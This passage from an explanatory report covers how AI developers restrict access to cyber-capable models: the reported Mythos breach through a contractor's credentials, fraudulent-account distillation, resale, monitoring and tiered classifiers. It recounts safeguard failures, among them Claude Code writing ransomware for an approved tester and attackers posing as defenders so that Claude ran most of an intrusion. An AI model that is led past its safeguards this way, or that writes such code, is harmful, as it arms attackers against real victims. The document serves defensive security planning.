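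| Question | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, regularly since the day of the announcement |
| How did they get in? | The report concerned a vendor's environment | They used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor, plus leaked information that helped them locate the model |
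| How far did they get? | No sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on Anthropic's own systems | They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models |
| What did they do with the model? | Not addressed | Nothing related to cybersecurity |

The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how it got in or what else it had done. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that, according to Bloomberg, the group still had access. All these reports date from the first three days, before Anthropic had finished investigating, so none of them establishes the cause.

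Anthropic's assurance about its own systems is relevant to the safety of the model's weights and other customers' data. But Mythos was restricted because it could write working exploits. The assurance doesn't address that risk, because someone who reaches the model through a vendor can also ask it for an exploit.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A rough calculation supports him. If 3,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. With 300 people it is about 26%. Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China had already done so. The incident makes that more plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone else used the same route.

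### Which controls could have helped

If the source's account is right, the main failure was in authorization. A contractor's employee had valid credentials, and the group used them to reach a model that Anthropic had reserved for others. The most useful control would have been a check in front of Mythos that let each outside account call only the models its current job required. Finding out where the model was would then not have given the group access to it.

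Time limits would have helped if the contractor's employee had no evaluation to do that day. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, recommends just-in-time access for third parties, separate infrastructure for preview models, and detailed logs.

A hardware key might have made less difference. It would have stopped other forum members from signing in with a copied password, but the account's owner belonged to the group and could have signed in with the key and sent requests for everyone else.

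Monitoring for attacks might not have caught the group either, because it reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape notice. An investigator would have had a better chance with a log that linked each request to a named evaluator and a job, since these requests weren't part of any job.

Hardware keys for every employee and reviews of every role at the Glasswing partners could not have affected this route, because those measures protect only the partners' own accounts. Anthropic's settings for ordinary business customers would have helped only if the vendor's environment used them, and the April reports don't describe that environment in enough detail to tell whether it did.

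A gateway can enforce a contract that tells evaluators which models they may use by rejecting requests for any other model. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", which is a fair criticism of the contract but not of the gateway. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. But the developer can limit the damage from a vendor's poor security, because it decides what the vendor's credentials give access to.

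### One model, several identity systems

Customers can reach the same model through the developer's app, its API, several cloud platforms and other companies' products. Contractors and employees may also use test systems that customers never see. Each route can have its own accounts, administrators and logs. An employee who loses her ChatGPT account when she leaves a company may still have a login to its Amazon cloud, where Claude may be available.

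Customers also reach Anthropic's models through Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts. Those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users.

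Cloud providers could do some of the checking. Ansari discusses earlier proposals for them to verify customers and keep records on behalf of regulators. He notes that this is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers book long jobs, than for everyday use, where software sends many small requests. He also finds that the available controls work only if whoever serves the model cooperates. A developer that sells through a partner therefore has to trust the partner to enforce its rules, or test whether it does.

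The table shows how the two cyber programmes work on each route.

| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise app | All tiers, assigned by role | Blue and Red, assigned by role; in Codex the user also turns on a switch |
| Smaller plans | Defense Access only, which turns on automatically after approval | Individuals can normally have only Blue |
| Developer's own API | All tiers, assigned by workspace | Blue and Red, assigned by project |
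| Amazon Bedrock | Only organisations with a data retention exemption, for now | Available with OpenAI's approval, through the customer's AWS account team |
| Claude Platform on AWS or Google Cloud | All tiers, turned on for each linked account | Not applicable |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | All tiers, with data sharing turned on for each model and location | Not mentioned in the onboarding guide |
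| Microsoft Foundry | All tiers, after the customer deploys a Claude model and links its subscription | Not mentioned in the onboarding guide |
| Other companies' products | Defense and Red Team Access on linked platforms | Partners do the work and give the customer the findings |

Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers, doesn't yet support this. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from its data retention rules. It plans to admit others through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this system as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

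Anthropic's list of routes is easy to misread. It shows all three tiers for Bedrock with a note that they require the new system, which isn't generally available yet. A company that wants to use Amazon's cloud now can ask about an exemption or use Claude Platform on AWS, which has no such restriction.

Approval on one route doesn't always carry over to another. Anthropic treats a company's Claude and Claude Console accounts as separate organisations, and each needs its own application. OpenAI approves a company once for both its workspace and its API, but administrators have to turn access on and off separately for each, and turning it off is easier to forget.

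On cloud platforms, an administrator runs a command to prove she controls an account, links the account to the company's approval and turns on the tier. Anthropic doesn't describe a way to divide access by role within a linked account, so the company would have to use the cloud's own permissions to keep other employees out. It's safer to give each tier its own cloud account, as Anthropic recommends.

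A company can link more cloud accounts later without applying again. Anthropic says an administrator must also turn on the tier for each new account on Bedrock and Google Cloud Agent Platform. It doesn't say this about the other clouds, so the tier may turn on automatically there. The example company should check the setting whenever anyone links an account.

### Testing every route

The example company starts by listing its routes to the model. Administrators can find many of them in invoices, cloud accounts, lists of API keys, network logs and the linked accounts page in Anthropic's Verification Portal. They should also ask staff, because an employee may have paid for a subscription with a personal card.

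Suppose the company finds eight routes:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, including Codex
- a project for GPT-6 Cyber in OpenAI's API
- Claude Enterprise
- the testers' workspace in Claude Console
- an AWS account linked to Anthropic's programme
- the internal chat page
- the self-hosted model
- an old test server that still holds a working API key.

Six kinds of caller on eight routes make 48 tests, though a few combinations don't apply. The company should write down the expected result of each test in advance, so that nobody explains away a surprising one afterwards. These are the expected results for four of the routes:

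| Caller | Codex, signed in with ChatGPT | OpenAI API, GPT-6 Cyber | Claude Console, testers' workspace | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tester | Relaxed safeguards if her switch is on | Relaxed safeguards | Relaxed safeguards | Allowed |
| Ordinary employee | Standard safeguards, no Cyber models | Can't get a key for the project | Can't use the workspace | Refused |
| Removed employee | Can't sign in, and her open session stops working | Any key she could have copied no longer works | Can't sign in, and her open session stops working | Refused once her token expires or the gateway blocks her ID |
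| Contractor | Can't sign in | Can't get a key for the project | Can't use the workspace | Refused |
| Key from the wrong project or workspace | Not applicable | Refused | Standard safeguards | Refused |
| Unlisted network address | Depends on the company's sign-in rules | Refused | Depends on the company's sign-in rules | Refused |

The contractor's tests should fail on every route, because he should be using his own firm's account. If one succeeds, somebody at the company has probably lent him a login or added him to a group as a favour.

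OpenAI requires a list of approved network addresses for calling GPT-6 Cyber through its API, but doesn't describe the same requirement for people who sign in to Codex. Someone who steals a tester's Codex session might therefore be able to use the model from anywhere. The testers' company has to decide whether they may work from other networks, and then replace "depends" in the table with "works" or "refused".

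Administrators can create test accounts for these tests and give each the same groups and roles as the person it stands for. They shouldn't borrow real people's credentials. For the removed employee, they make an account with the tester role, sign in, and remove the account while its session is still open.

Testers also need a request that ordinary and relaxed safeguards treat differently. OpenAI suggests asking for the React exploit described earlier, which should run only on the tester's own machine, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will respond.

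### Why a missing menu entry or one refusal proves nothing

The list of models that OpenAI's API returns may omit an approved model or include an unapproved one. Hiding a model from a menu doesn't necessarily stop a program from calling it by name. A test of an ordinary employee's access therefore has to send a direct request for the restricted model, not just check the employee's menu.

OpenAI also lists out-of-date credentials and incorrect model IDs as causes of a refusal. Mythos becomes available on the cloud platforms about five business days after Anthropic approves a customer, so a test on the first day would fail even if the administrator had set everything up correctly.

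A refusal can also be misleading. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI offers relaxed safeguards through its Responses API but not through Chat Completions, another way of calling its models. A request to the Responses API that omits the Daybreak setting also gets standard safeguards. If an administrator tested an accountant's access through Chat Completions or without the Daybreak setting, a refusal wouldn't show that the accountant lacked special access, because an approved tester would be refused too.

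With some models, you can learn almost nothing from a refusal about which level of access a user has. In the OpenAI results described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete 98.5% of advanced attack requests with ordinary access and 98.0% with the filters removed. A single refusal of such a request is therefore only about 1.005 times as likely with ordinary access as without the filters (0.985 / 0.980).

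GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the same requests, so a refusal is about 20 times as likely from Sol with ordinary access (0.985 / 0.050). A properly approved user would still see 5% of requests fail. An administrator who ran one such test on each of the 12 testers would have a 46% chance of seeing at least one failure even if nothing was wrong with the testers' access.

The best remedy is to test in pairs. The administrator sends a request as a permitted tester, then sends the same request as the ordinary employee, with the same model, settings and network address. If the tester succeeds several times and the employee never does, the control probably works. If both fail, the test is inconclusive. Administrators can also use the Test tool in ChatGPT's Admin console to compare the results with the settings.

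For each test, the company should record the account, route, model ID, settings, time, request ID and full error message. OpenAI asks for most of these details when a customer reports a problem. Unlike an error code, a written refusal usually comes from the model or its filters.

The company should repeat the tests when it adds a route, when a developer changes its rules and when a new restricted model arrives. A developer should act sooner and check whether its vendors' accounts can reach a new model before announcing it, because the forum's members reportedly got into Mythos on the day it was announced.

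### How long access survives removal

According to OpenAI, role changes in ChatGPT take up to 5 minutes to take effect, changes to a workspace's Daybreak access about 10 minutes, and changes to an API project's Daybreak access up to about 15 minutes. Administrators need these figures to know when to test a new permission. OpenAI doesn't say whether removing a permission takes as long, or whether it cancels existing sessions and tokens.

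How much that matters depends on how the service checks permissions. If it looks up the user's current permissions at every request, access ends when the change takes effect. If it relies on a token, the token's lifetime adds to the delay, as it does in the self-hosted system.

Suppose an administrator removes a tester's Daybreak access in ChatGPT. If OpenAI checks her access at every request, she loses it after about 10 minutes. If OpenAI instead relied on a hypothetical one-hour token, she could keep access for about 70 minutes. With a hypothetical 12-hour session, she could keep it for about 12 hours and 10 minutes.

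The next table covers other credentials from the example company. It assumes that the services don't cancel existing tokens.

| What the administrator does | What can still work | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off Daybreak for an API project | Relaxed safeguards | About 15 minutes |
| The same | The project's API key, for ordinary use | Until somebody deletes the key |
| Archives the scanner's federation rule in Claude Console | An access token with a 600-second limit | 10 minutes |
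| Cuts off the scanner only at its identity provider | An unused one-hour identity token, and the access token it buys | 65 minutes |
| Removes the login of someone who generated a key for Claude on Amazon's cloud | The key, with its default lifetime | Up to 12 hours |

The assumption is certainly correct for the 10-minute tokens that Claude presents to a company's own gateway. The example company can test it for the others using the test account for the removed employee. It removes the account while a session is open, then runs a script that sends a harmless request from that session every minute and records when the last one succeeds. If access ends after about 10 minutes, the service probably checks current permissions. If access continues for an hour or more, administrators need to end sessions themselves whenever someone leaves.

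They should do this in the right order. If an administrator ends a tester's sessions before blocking her sign-in, she can simply sign in again. The administrator should therefore:

1. block the tester's sign-in at the identity provider
2. end her open sessions in each product
3. remove her groups and direct roles, since any one of them can keep her access alive
4. delete or replace every API key she could have copied
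5. remove her from cloud accounts and other companies' products that have their own lists of users.

If the company is dismissing her and expects trouble, it should finish the first two steps before telling her.

Steps 4 and 5 usually take longest because somebody has to remember them. The delay on each route is the time before anyone acts, plus the time the change needs to take effect, plus the token's lifetime if existing tokens still work. She keeps some access until the slowest route is closed. If she loses ChatGPT access in 10 minutes but nobody removes her AWS login until a review 90 days later, she still has access for 90 days, and shortening token lifetimes from an hour to ten minutes would not change that.

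### Reviewing who still needs access

In an access review, someone goes through every restricted permission and decides whether its holder still needs it. Underhill recommends regular audits of permissions for employees, contractors and partners. The review catches permissions that the steps for leavers missed, and those that people no longer need after changing jobs within the company.

More frequent reviews leave fewer forgotten permissions active. If a company overlooks permissions at a steady rate and each review catches all of them, a forgotten permission stays active for half the interval between reviews on average. When reviewers find only 80%, the rest stay active at least until the next review.

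| Time between reviews | Forgotten permissions at any time, if reviewers find all of them | If reviewers find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 3 | 4.5 |
| 12 months | 12 | 18 |

On average, a monthly review that misses one in five does better than a perfect quarterly one. But nobody can check 400 people carefully every month, so the example company should reserve monthly reviews for its 12 testers, 5 administrators, scanner and emergency accounts. It could review the rest of the security team every three months.

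The lead tester is better placed than an administrator to review the testers' access, because she knows who still does the work. Someone else, such as the head of security, should review the lead tester's own access. The reviewer should see each person's tier, the routes it covers, the reason for the access and the date it was last used. Access should end unless someone confirms that the person still needs it. Otherwise, a reviewer could leave everyone's access in place by ignoring a review request.

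Interpreting the date of last use takes some judgement. A tester who hasn't used the restricted tier for three months probably doesn't need it, and can activate it again later if the company uses just-in-time elevation. But an emergency account is expected to go unused.

The review should also cover things that don't belong to one person, such as API keys, service accounts, federation rules and linked cloud accounts. Each needs a named owner. If nobody claims a key, an administrator can disable it for a week before deleting it, in case an important program depends on it.

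Anthropic's rules add further checks for the two higher tiers. A company can give access only to people on the team named in its application, and everyone it adds must meet the tier's security requirements. An approved company has also declared that it uses company-controlled devices, limits outgoing network connections and carries out background checks. The reviewer should confirm that these statements are still true. For example, the statement about devices would be false if a new tester used his own laptop while waiting for a company one.

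A developer can't review its partners' and contractors' access on its own, because only they know who has changed jobs. It can require each of them to send a current list of names every month, and cut off any account whose holder isn't on it. It can also compare the list with its own records of which models each person used, and ask about any model that the person's work didn't require.

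## Approved users who misuse, share or resell access

An access review can confirm that each of the example company's 12 testers still needs the restricted tier. It can't show whether she uses it only on systems she has permission to attack. This is the main objection to access control built around identity, and it runs as follows:

1. Identity checks establish who a user is.
2. Whether a request for attack code is harmful depends on what the user intends and whether the target's owner has agreed.
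3. Knowing who a user is reveals neither her intentions nor the owner's agreement.
4. Therefore identity checks can't, by themselves, stop approved users from doing harm.

A passport check establishes only who someone is, but developers ask for more in the higher tiers. A firm with a long record of authorised tests is less likely to attack others without permission than an applicant picked at random. That record is some evidence of the firm's intentions, though it is little help in predicting what any one employee will do.

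For most security work, the harm depends on purpose and permission. The example company can use an exploit to confirm that its payment server needs a fix, and a thief can use the same exploit to break into a competitor's server. Ransomware is one exception, and a developer can refuse all requests to write it without knowing who is asking.

The hardest claim to answer is that identity reveals neither intent nor permission. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an attack on about 30 organisations by a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group posed to Claude as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. A business check might have exposed that pretence, but a state can also register a real company and hire qualified testers. An honest tester can also become dishonest,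 for example if she falls into debt a year after her employer was approved.

Permission is easier to check than intent. A developer could require a company to prove that it controls a target, much as Anthropic requires administrators to prove that they control a cloud account. This would work for a test of the company's own website but not for an exploit for a published flaw, because a user can get one from the model without saying which of thousands of vulnerable servers it is for.

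The conclusion therefore holds only because it includes the words "by themselves". Identity checks also let a developer hold someone responsible for misuse, which may discourage it.

### Whom the threat of punishment deters

Suppose a user would gain b from misusing her access and lose L if caught, and thinks the chance of being caught is q. If she cares only about the expected gain, the threat deters her when:

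q × L > b

A tester who could sell her access for $20,000, but would lose a career worth $300,000 to her if caught, should refuse if she thinks the chance of being caught is above about 7%. Verified identity raises that chance because the developer can connect the activity to a name. It also increases what she would lose, because a ban can apply to her next account and prosecutors know whom to charge.

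Her employer also risks losing access, which Anthropic can narrow or withdraw at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. If one tester's misuse could make the other 11 lose their tools, the company has a good reason to supervise her. It also has a reason to keep quiet about any misuse it discovers before Anthropic does.

The threat of punishment does little to deter a state's hackers, who can work beyond the reach of foreign courts. Someone using a stolen identity leaves its real owner to face questions, and the founders of a sham firm may already plan to abandon it. An employee acting in anger may not consider the consequences.

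### Accounts opened in bulk

The largest documented abuses involved copying a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, rather than using the model to attack computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method in general, but accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude.

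| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% |

These add up to at least 16.55 million exchanges, which agrees with Anthropic's total of "over 16 million" and averages about 690 per account. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges.

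Anthropic later reported a bigger campaign. It told US officials that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Eastland in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June 2026. Over those 45 days, each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day. A programmer could easily reach that number in ordinary work, so a daily limit on each account would have had to be very low to interfere with the campaign.

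Anthropic caught the earlier campaigns by comparing accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless unless tens of thousands of variations on it come from hundreds of accounts.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It says other companies in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms. The three developers accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba had no comment on the later accusation. Fortune (2026) covers the dispute over whether such copying is theft or standard industry practice, but the fraudulent accounts are a problem for access control in either case.

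This evidence supports the objection less than its scale suggests. The accounts were fraudulent, so the failure was in identity proofing, and improving that is a reasonable response. If a false identity good enough to pass costs $50, 25,000 of them cost $1.25 million, and every ban means buying another. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. It doesn't say that any of the 24,000 accounts had relaxed cyber safeguards, but a vetted programme for security researchers is clearly an attractive target.

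### Resale and sharing

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The passage Martin quotes suggests that closing down the resellers would have a limited effect, because their customers could switch to open models. It doesn't give the resellers' share of the problem or suggest that they sell access to restricted tiers.

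Resellers can get access through stolen API keys, fraudulent accounts or a customer's genuine account. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, though it doesn't say whether these were among the 24,000. The network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

A genuine customer who resells access is harder to catch than a fraudster because the customer's company exists and its employees sign in correctly. A developer might notice an account that is busy for 20 hours a day, but a tester who leaves an agent running overnight produces the same pattern.

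OpenAI doesn't let ordinary Daybreak customers serve outsiders at all, while Anthropic considers each service or product separately. It divides these into three kinds:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
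- Anything else, such as a product in which customers can write prompts, isn't yet open to applications.

This distinction is sensible because a customer who can't instruct the model can't directly ask it for an exploit. But the rule depends on firms describing their products honestly. A criminal reseller would not apply, and the developer could remove him only after discovering the resale.

Sharing can also be casual. One of the example company's testers might let a developer use her laptop for an afternoon because his own request keeps getting refused. He doesn't pay her and may have a good reason, but the log will record his activity under her name, and neither the company nor Anthropic has approved him for the tier.

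### Misuse by approved users

In their programme descriptions, Anthropic and OpenAI report no case of an approved member deliberately using relaxed safeguards against a victim. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Anthropic's three tiers have existed only since October, a victim may never learn which model wrote an exploit, and developers choose which cases to publish.

Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes exceeding his permission as an approved user in Anthropic's programme, which he joined in April. According to his approval, he still wouldn't be able to write ransomware, but Claude Code wrote some when he asked. He was testing the safeguard rather than attacking anyone. Anthropic has since reorganised the programme, so his result may not apply to the current tiers.

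An approved user could also cause harm without meaning to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a trusted testing partner that can switch off developers' cyber filters. In 122 trials on simulated networks, it ran seven models with the filters off and gave them access to the open internet. An agent that went beyond the scope of the test could attack a real system. Vetting couldn't prevent this, because AISI's identity, purpose and authority are not in doubt.

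### Why leaks become likelier as the group grows

David Lindner, the security chief who called the Mythos Preview leak nearly inevitable, also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each addition to the approved group made such a leak more likely. If n people each have an independent chance p of leaking access in a year, whether by selling it, lending it or losing control of it, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

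With p = 0.1%, the results are:

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (the example company's testers) | 1.2% | 0.012 |
| 75 (the limit for one organisation in Red Team Access) | 7.2% | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,500 (20 organisations at that limit) | 78% | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

Seat limits keep the risk at each organisation low, but they don't limit the number of organisations. Growing from 1,000 to 5,000 people also does more damage than the middle column suggests, because it multiplies the average number of leaks by five. By that stage the developer should assume access will leak every year, and put more effort into finding and closing leaks quickly.

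The 0.1% is only an illustration. At 0.01%, the chance for 1,000 people would be about 10%.

Leaks are also probably not independent. Colleagues share managers, equipment and habits, so if one person at a firm lends out a login, others there probably do too. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 people work for 20 firms of 50, and each firm has a 0.1% chance each year of leaking all its accounts together and otherwise leaks none. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. The average is still one leaked account a year, but leaks are rare and each involves 50 accounts. Real groups probably fall between this case and full independence. A developer that relied on the 63% figure might expect frequent small leaks and be unprepared for a firm leaking all its accounts at once.

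### Rules for people and devices

Anthropic applies all the controls in the next table to its two higher tiers by default, although several rest on the customer's own declaration.

| Control | What it makes harder | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unapproved use for third parties | Selling access openly | Secret resale |
| Named team | Adding friends or outsiders to the tier | A named tester runs requests for someone else |
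| Background checks | Hiring someone with a known criminal record | A first offence, or a change after hiring |
| Company-controlled devices | Using the tier where the company can't inspect the machine | A tester photographs the screen |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Attacking an outside server from a work machine | A tester carries the exploit to another machine |
| Automated monitoring | Repeated or coordinated misuse | Misuse that resembles an authorised test |
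| Human review of alerts | Punishing honest users for false alarms | Misuse that never sets off an alert |

Together these controls make casual misuse inconvenient and organised resale risky. A tester who wants one exploit for private use can still get it by asking during a genuine test of the same software, and only monitoring has much chance of catching her.

Helton compares the cyber programmes with US know-your-customer rules, which require banks to identify customers and establish what normal activity looks like for each one. Banks keep checking after they have identified a customer, and look more closely at those who pose a higher risk. The comparison is weaker on liability, because US law holds banks responsible for failing to make these checks, while Helton expects that it will take a lawsuit to settle what AI developers owe the victims of their customers.

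### Why Anthropic keeps prompts and answers

An attacker can be hard to spot because they can divide a job into requests that each look like ordinary research. The same is true of a thief using a company's API key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitoring system needs a record of earlier requests to connect them to later ones.

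Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that this overrode their existing agreements and that they couldn't opt out. Retention is also the default for everyone in Anthropic's cyber programme.

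Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detection requires keeping data for "a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company doesn't argue that this period has to be 30 days. A patient attacker can try to work around any limit by spacing out requests. Suppose a detector examines 30 days of traffic and needs five related requests to raise an alarm. An attacker who sends one every eight days never has more than four in that window. But a job of 20 requests then takes 152 days, by which time the target may have fixed the flaw.

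The rule conflicted with promises that customers had made to others. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold safety reports, and strict rules govern who may read them. If Anthropic stored such material, customers might also have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. Security teams' prompts may describe unfixed flaws, and anyone who stole the archive would learn how to break in. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

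In September Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it had a replacement ready. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can also join the cyber programme without retention, but only for internal work. As a result, some organisations can have relaxed safeguards while Anthropic analyses their requests only one at a time, which it considers insufficient.

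### Monitoring without reading the content

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer systems that look for patterns across requests without letting their staff read the requests. Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI described its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
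|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if OpenAI stores the content |
| What the customer receives | An alert, which its staff investigate | A full alert, which its staff investigate |
| What the developer's staff receive | An alert without the related content | The category and severity |
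| Progress | Public beta since November 2026 | Preview in August 2026, now a condition for using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention |

Anthropic's customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but in their own accounts and at their own expense. Metz reports that software run by the cloud service scans the data occasionally, for 15 minutes at a time. These scans can reveal a long campaign, but a single exploit may do damage before the next scan.

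Leaving the investigation to customers makes it easier to tell an authorised test from a crime. Nearly everything a red team does looks like an attack to an automated system or a reviewer at Anthropic, but the example company can look up whether anyone approved a test of that server that week. The company needs people outside the testing team to do this, or a dishonest tester might be asked to investigate herself. The head of security could receive the alerts, and someone else outside the team could control the stored data.

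The same arrangement works badly if the company itself is the culprit. A firm that resells access will learn from the alerts that somebody has noticed a pattern, and can then invent an explanation. OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act, and customers can share content to appeal. But an honest firm may refuse to share content because of its duties to clients, and a guilty one can give the same reason. OpenAI then has to decide whether to cut off a customer based on an alert it can't examine.

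OpenAI doesn't give independent researchers this choice on personal accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to consumer plans and that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either. A researcher who has promised a client secrecy should check her plan's data settings before pasting in the client's code.

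However the data is stored, a company can monitor only the use of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic, and adds that more sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid detection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Eastland. If they did the same for cyberattacks, they could detect someone who splits a job between their services, but not someone who gets one difficult exploit from a restricted model and does the rest on his own computer with an open model.

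## Limiting what the model returns, whoever asks

Two other controls can still help when vetting and monitoring miss a dishonest tester. The developer can withhold some answers from everyone, including approved users, or share the results of a model's work without letting people instruct the model.

### Filters that stay on after approval

Classifiers are small AI programs that check requests to the main model and its answers, and block those that look dangerous. After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic described the four categories that the model's cyber classifiers try to tell apart:

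- Prohibited use helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware and sabotage of water or power systems.
- High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and breaking into networks, which penetration testers do every day.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, mostly helps defenders.
- Benign use includes fixing known flaws, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

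Anthropic aimed to block prohibited and high-risk requests from every Fable 5 user. It expected to keep blocking the high-risk ones until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". The tiers it introduced in October limit access in this way for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The next table uses the July categories and October tiers to show whether the model should help with five requests.

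| Request | No approval | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw that somebody has already identified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that a reported flaw is real | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write an exploit for an authorised test | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test a power grid's controls with permission | No | No | No | Yes |
| Destroy the data on thousands of machines | No | No | No | No |

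In every tier, Anthropic also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this stops only people who reveal their purpose. The blocks can fail, as they did when Claude Code wrote ransomware for Helton.

A simple rule shows why approval should change some of these answers but not others. For a given request, let:

- o be the odds that a user in the group is malicious
- k be how many times likelier a malicious user is to make the request than an honest one
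- H be the harm if a malicious user gets the answer
- B be the benefit if an honest user gets it.

The developer should then refuse when the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit:

refuse ⇔ o × k × H > B

In the earlier screening example, about one applicant in 200 was malicious, compared with one in 1,900 approved users. Suppose malicious users are 20 times as likely to ask for an exploit, and the harm from giving one to a malicious user is 50 times the benefit of giving one to a legitimate user (H = 50, B = 1). The left side is then about 5 for unscreened users, so the developer should refuse, and about 0.5 for approved users, so the developer should answer. If the request is instead for code that wipes data, with H at 1,000, the left side is about 11 even for approved users, so the developer should refuse them too.

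Nobody has measured these quantities for a real programme. The rule also sets one policy for each tier, so a malicious person who passes vetting receives the same answers as everyone else in it.

OpenAI blocks less in its most permissive tier. In May, it said its safeguards would still stop vetted defenders from using GPT-5.5 to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. In August, it published several models' responses to a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts browser cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without its filters, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might need such a tool to show a client how malware steals sessions, but a thief could also use it to steal them.

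GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced test requests described earlier. After security researchers complained of persistent refusals, OpenAI trained the model's replacement to refuse far less. Because the replacement refuses so few requests, the safety of that tier depends mainly on who gets access and what they do with the model.

OpenAI also limits what its coding agent can do, regardless of what the model produces. In August it began steering Daybreak customers in Codex away from full access and towards auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run and can block those likely to be destructive. Customers can write their own review policy, so the example company could allow actions only against systems whose owners had authorised a test that week. Neither an identity check nor a classifier can establish whether an owner has done so. But a tester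 could still copy the exploit and run it elsewhere.

### What the published error rates measure

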